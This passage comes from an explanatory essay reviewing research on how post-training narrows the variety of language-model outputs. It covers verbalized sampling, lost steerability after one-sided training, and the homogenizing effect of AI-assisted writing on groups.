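| Random draws | The outcome, in set proportions | Random strings came close to a true random generator | Lists avoid natural repeats |
| Travel choices | The destination | 34 or 35 places instead of 1 or 2 | No check against real travellers |
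| Simulated donors | The amount, matched to the person | Gap in totals halved | Error per person hardly changed |
| Survey respondents | Whole sets of answers | Probabilities usually gave better totals | Good totals don't show realistic individuals |
| Maths solutions | The method | More distinct steps | New methods not established |
| Maths training questions | The problem | Test scores rose from 32.8% to as much as 37.5% | Some questions may be faulty |
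| One right answer | Nothing, except as guesses to check | Main answer about as accurate on average | Plain lists hurt some models, and most extra answers are wrong |
| Harmful requests | At most the wording of the refusal | Refusals fell by about one percentage point or less | Not tested against adapted attacks |

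## What can a request not bring back?

A request can't bring back answers that post-training has left a model unable to give, though different wording may bring out answers that have only become unlikely in reply to a direct request. Researchers have found signs of both kinds of loss. Also, when many people ask the same model for variety, each of them can get a varied reply that is much like everyone else's.

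### How much of the base model's variety returns?

Zhang and colleagues measured this most clearly in the Tulu 3 models, where they could compare the assistants' poems with the base model's. After DPO, poems from direct requests kept 23.8% of the base model's semantic diversity, and poems from verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the diversity lost with direct requests, but a third of the base model's diversity was still missing.

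Verbalized sampling scored about 30 out of 100 for variety at every stage of post-training, while the score for direct requests fell by half between SFT and DPO. So the variety lost during DPO seems mostly recoverable with a prompt. Any variety that the prompt didn't recover after DPO couldn't be recovered that way after SFT either.

Training may not have destroyed the missing third of the base model's diversity. Some of the base model's poems may have scored as different because they rambled, which isn't variety readers would want back. The test also used only one version of verbalized sampling, with five poems per list. On other models, longer lists and step-by-step reasoning produced more variety. But a diversity score measures how different the poems are from one another, so a prompt could restore the score without restoring the poems that the base model would have written.

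Questions with a fixed set of right answers avoid some of these problems. When Liu and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B give up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, it produced 96.5% of the right ones with a plain list and 97.8% with verbalized sampling. However, training was unlikely to have erased answers as basic as the days of the week.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that prompting alone does not recover all the variety a pretrained model can offer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and post-training changes the weights in them. The researchers put the pretrained weights back into a selected block of layers, left the rest unchanged, and gave the same verbalized sampling prompt to the ordinary assistant and the partly restored one. In all three model families tested, the restored version gave more varied answers, and a high share of them were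 still correct. Restoring pretrained weights therefore brought out usable answers that the prompt alone had missed.

### Does the loss have to be fixed in training?

Karouzos and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their study of Olmo 3. They write in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. They based this on the test in which they gave the Think models an empty reasoning section so that the models answered immediately. They didn't ask any model for a list, a different answer or a set of probabilities.

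The test supports the paper's narrower claim that users can't recover variety by switching a reasoning model to direct answers. For stories, skipping the reasoning raised semantic diversity by 0.046, while the gap between the base model and Think was about 0.34. For instructions with checkable requirements, it raised diversity by 0.025, while the gap was 0.153. The gain was small except on news summaries, where much of the extra variety probably came from bad answers.

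But a prompt can still reduce a loss of variety that is "in the weights." The weights determine a model's probabilities for every prompt, and low variety in its answers to one prompt doesn't imply low variety in its answers to another. The Tulu 3 result shows this in a different family of models. The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that no prompt will recover all the lost variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who dispute a similar conclusion in the Artificial Hivemind study, argue that the shape of the distribution affects whether a prompt can add variety. If models had only two metaphors for time, only a change to the models could add a third. But rarer metaphors already appear in replies to the ordinary request, so a different prompt could make them more common. They did not test whether every model has its own supply of rare metaphors.

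### Losing the ability to take the other side

A fixed habit is less of a problem if the model drops it when told to. For example, suggesting recipes with meat may be a reasonable default for a chatbot, provided it switches when a user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default, which is what it does when nobody specifies a perspective, from its steerability, which is how faithfully it adopts a perspective when told to. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable.

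The researchers' one-sided training, which left models favouring one side of a cultural dimension, drew on 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions, and they trained twelve copies of each model, one for each side of each dimension. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest.

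They then gave each copy three tests on the unseen questions:

- For the default, the model chose an answer with no perspective mentioned.
- For steerability, the prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it. A question counted only if the model followed both sides when asked.
- For recognition, the model had to say which answer matched a described side, without endorsing it. Again it had to get both sides right.

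These results are for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve copies. The default starts at 50% because each side is the trained one in turn.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Follows both sides | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After SFT, the model almost always gave the trained answer, whichever side it was prompted to take, and it could rarely match each answer to its side.

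The last row comes from a further round of training, in which the model learned only to label which answer matched which side. Most of the improvement came early in that round. The model also regained the ability to follow instructions about perspectives, including on questions about work and family, although it wasn't trained to do this. Its default mostly stayed where it was. The extra training may have uncovered an ability the model still had, or it may have taught the ability again, since it supplied correct labels for both sides. Some of the improvement may also have carried over because the recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts. In either case, restoring the ability took further training rather than a request.

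### How far does this apply to ordinary chatbots?

The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the loss. The researchers also removed the two options and had the model answer in its own words. An AI judge rated how well each answer matched the requested side, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement. When the instructions were to take the untrained side, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Some copies of the model that never chose the untrained side's option could still argue for that side.

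Strong training toward one default also didn't always destroy steerability. In the experiments with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty for leaving the starting model (β = 2), but fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). A developer could therefore give a model a firm default while keeping it able to respond in other ways.

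Dierking and colleagues caution that their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. Their results for GPT-4.1 mini support this caution, since it was already a trained assistant before the experiment and remained highly steerable on these questions. But the preference data didn't have to be unanimous to set the default. In RLHF with a very weak penalty, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side 92% of the time when all the preference data favoured it, 93% when three quarters did, and 70% when only 55% did.

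For released models, Dierking and colleagues cite *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), which found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. So some loss probably occurs in practice, but far less than the fall from 88% to 0.9%. Requests for another joke or another car seem to work well on current models. I'd expect trouble first when a user asks for a convincing argument from a perspective that training has disfavoured, and counting different answers wouldn't reveal it.

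### A varied list that everyone gets

Suppose a model can still produce everything, but it answers every request for five coffee jokes with the same five. If 100 users ask, each sees five different jokes, but the 500 jokes they receive include only five distinct ones.

How much this matters depends on how people choose from the list. If everyone gets the same five jokes and picks one at random, two users will choose the same joke 20% of the time. If they each make a direct request that returns one joke 90% of the time, they will match at least 81% of the time. So even identical lists can help, but they add no variety if everyone takes the first joke.

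Real lists overlap a lot, though they aren't identical. In the product-idea experiment by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol moved on to new categories within a conversation about as readily as people did, but its pooled ideas covered only a third as many combinations as theirs. Someone reading a single conversation would not have noticed this gap.

Using different models may add some variety. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) repeatedly asked nine models for ranked lists in response to the 100 test prompts from the Hivemind study. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list, average agreement was only 0.03 for the 13 broadest prompts, compared with 0.24 for the 24 narrowest. So the models shared some favourites, but their lists mostly differed when the prompt was broad. In a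 version of the test with personas, software correctly identified which model had written a set of lists 88% of the time. Given the model, it identified which of five personas was in use only 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Changing the model apparently changes a list more than changing the persona does, at least for these personas.

### What happens when people write with AI

People don't usually publish a chatbot's list as it stands, but two experiments from 2024 suggested that their own choices don't restore all the lost variety. Doshi and Hauser gave writers AI-generated story ideas, and Anderson and colleagues studied people who generated ideas with ChatGPT. According to the summary in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), AI ideas improved the rated creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike, and the ideas that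 people produced with ChatGPT were also more alike.

In 2025, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed data from earlier experiments of this kind. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. HR Dive reports that nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", and that the ideas from people without ChatGPT were all unique.

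These studies compare a group that uses AI with a group that doesn't. Real populations are mixed, and Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, work out what happens in between. If a share x of people use the assistant, the average difference between two people's work is

(1 − x)² · D_alone + x² · D_AI + 2x(1 − x) · D_mixed

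D_alone is the average difference between two pieces written without AI, D_AI is the average difference between two written with it, and D_mixed is the average difference between one of each. The formula weights the three kinds of pair by how often they occur. The next table uses invented values of 0.6 for D_alone and 0.3 for D_AI.

| Share using AI | Variety if D_mixed is 0.6 | Variety if D_mixed is 0.7 |
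|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first people to use the AI barely reduce the group's variety, and may even increase it if the AI suggests things that people wouldn't, as in the last column. Most of the loss comes later, when the comparisons are mainly between AI users. A small trial could therefore make an assistant look harmless, or even beneficial, when universal use would be harmful.

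Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 short stories or scientific hypotheses for each combination of task and way of working. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

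Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when a person finished the AI's draft or the AI finished a person's. When the AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than those from people working alone, and the stories were slightly less so. Using five models and a pool of personas, instead of one model without personas, increased variety in most conditions. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing work from different groups, so the study can't show who would choose to use the assistant or how.

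### Who has the idea and who writes it down

An experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) seems to contradict the result about AI suggestions. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Variety fell when AI supplied the ideas but hardly changed when people thought of the metaphor and AI helped only with the explanation.

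I think the two results are closer than they look, because AI seems to reduce variety in whichever part it writes. A metaphor is so short that a suggested one is nearly a finished answer, and accepting it is much like copying. A person given a story idea still has to write the story. The measurements also differ, since Dong and Yakura's main comparison covered only the metaphors. When they included the explanations, text polished by AI was also more alike than text written without AI, and the two ways of using AI no longer differed.

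Among people working without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. Among those who used AI ideas, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. A group may lose some of the benefit of its members' differences, and a better prompt can't easily replace that. Dong and Yakura built personas from the real participants' backgrounds and had three models write the same metaphors. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had used AI ideas. The best simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people working alone. Having the models write in the participants' native languages and then translate increased variety but didn't close the gap. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 exceeded the level where the others stopped, and about one word in seven of its output was gibberish.

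In the product-idea experiment, by contrast, ordinary personas roughly matched people. Part of the difference may come from how variety was measured, since Dong and Yakura used embeddings and Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories. Embeddings can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because they shared so many phrases, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. I'd put more weight on the categories for products, but nobody has sorted Dong and Yakura's metaphors that way, and personas may also add less variety to metaphors than to product ideas.

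### How often do people ask again?

Individual users have little reason to fix this loss of variety. In both experiments on writing with AI, people could get better-rated work by using it, but the group's work as a whole became less varied. A prompt asking for variety also helps only the people who use it.

There is no good count of how many users ask for variety. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the nearest figures. It sorted user messages from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied the Hivemind study's prompts. In conversations with more than one user message, 4.77% of the messages asked the model to try again without saying what was wrong, and 26.51% asked it to try again with some feedback. Opening requests, one per conversation, made up 27.07%, so there was about one unexplained retry for every six of these conversations.

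Many of those retries must have been complaints about a bad answer, and some requests for variety, such as an opening "give me ten ideas", would fall into other categories. Still, the figures suggest that most people who continue a conversation move on to something new or correct what they were given. Someone who got a good story about a lighthouse keeper has little reason to ask for another, or to wonder how many other people got a story about one too.
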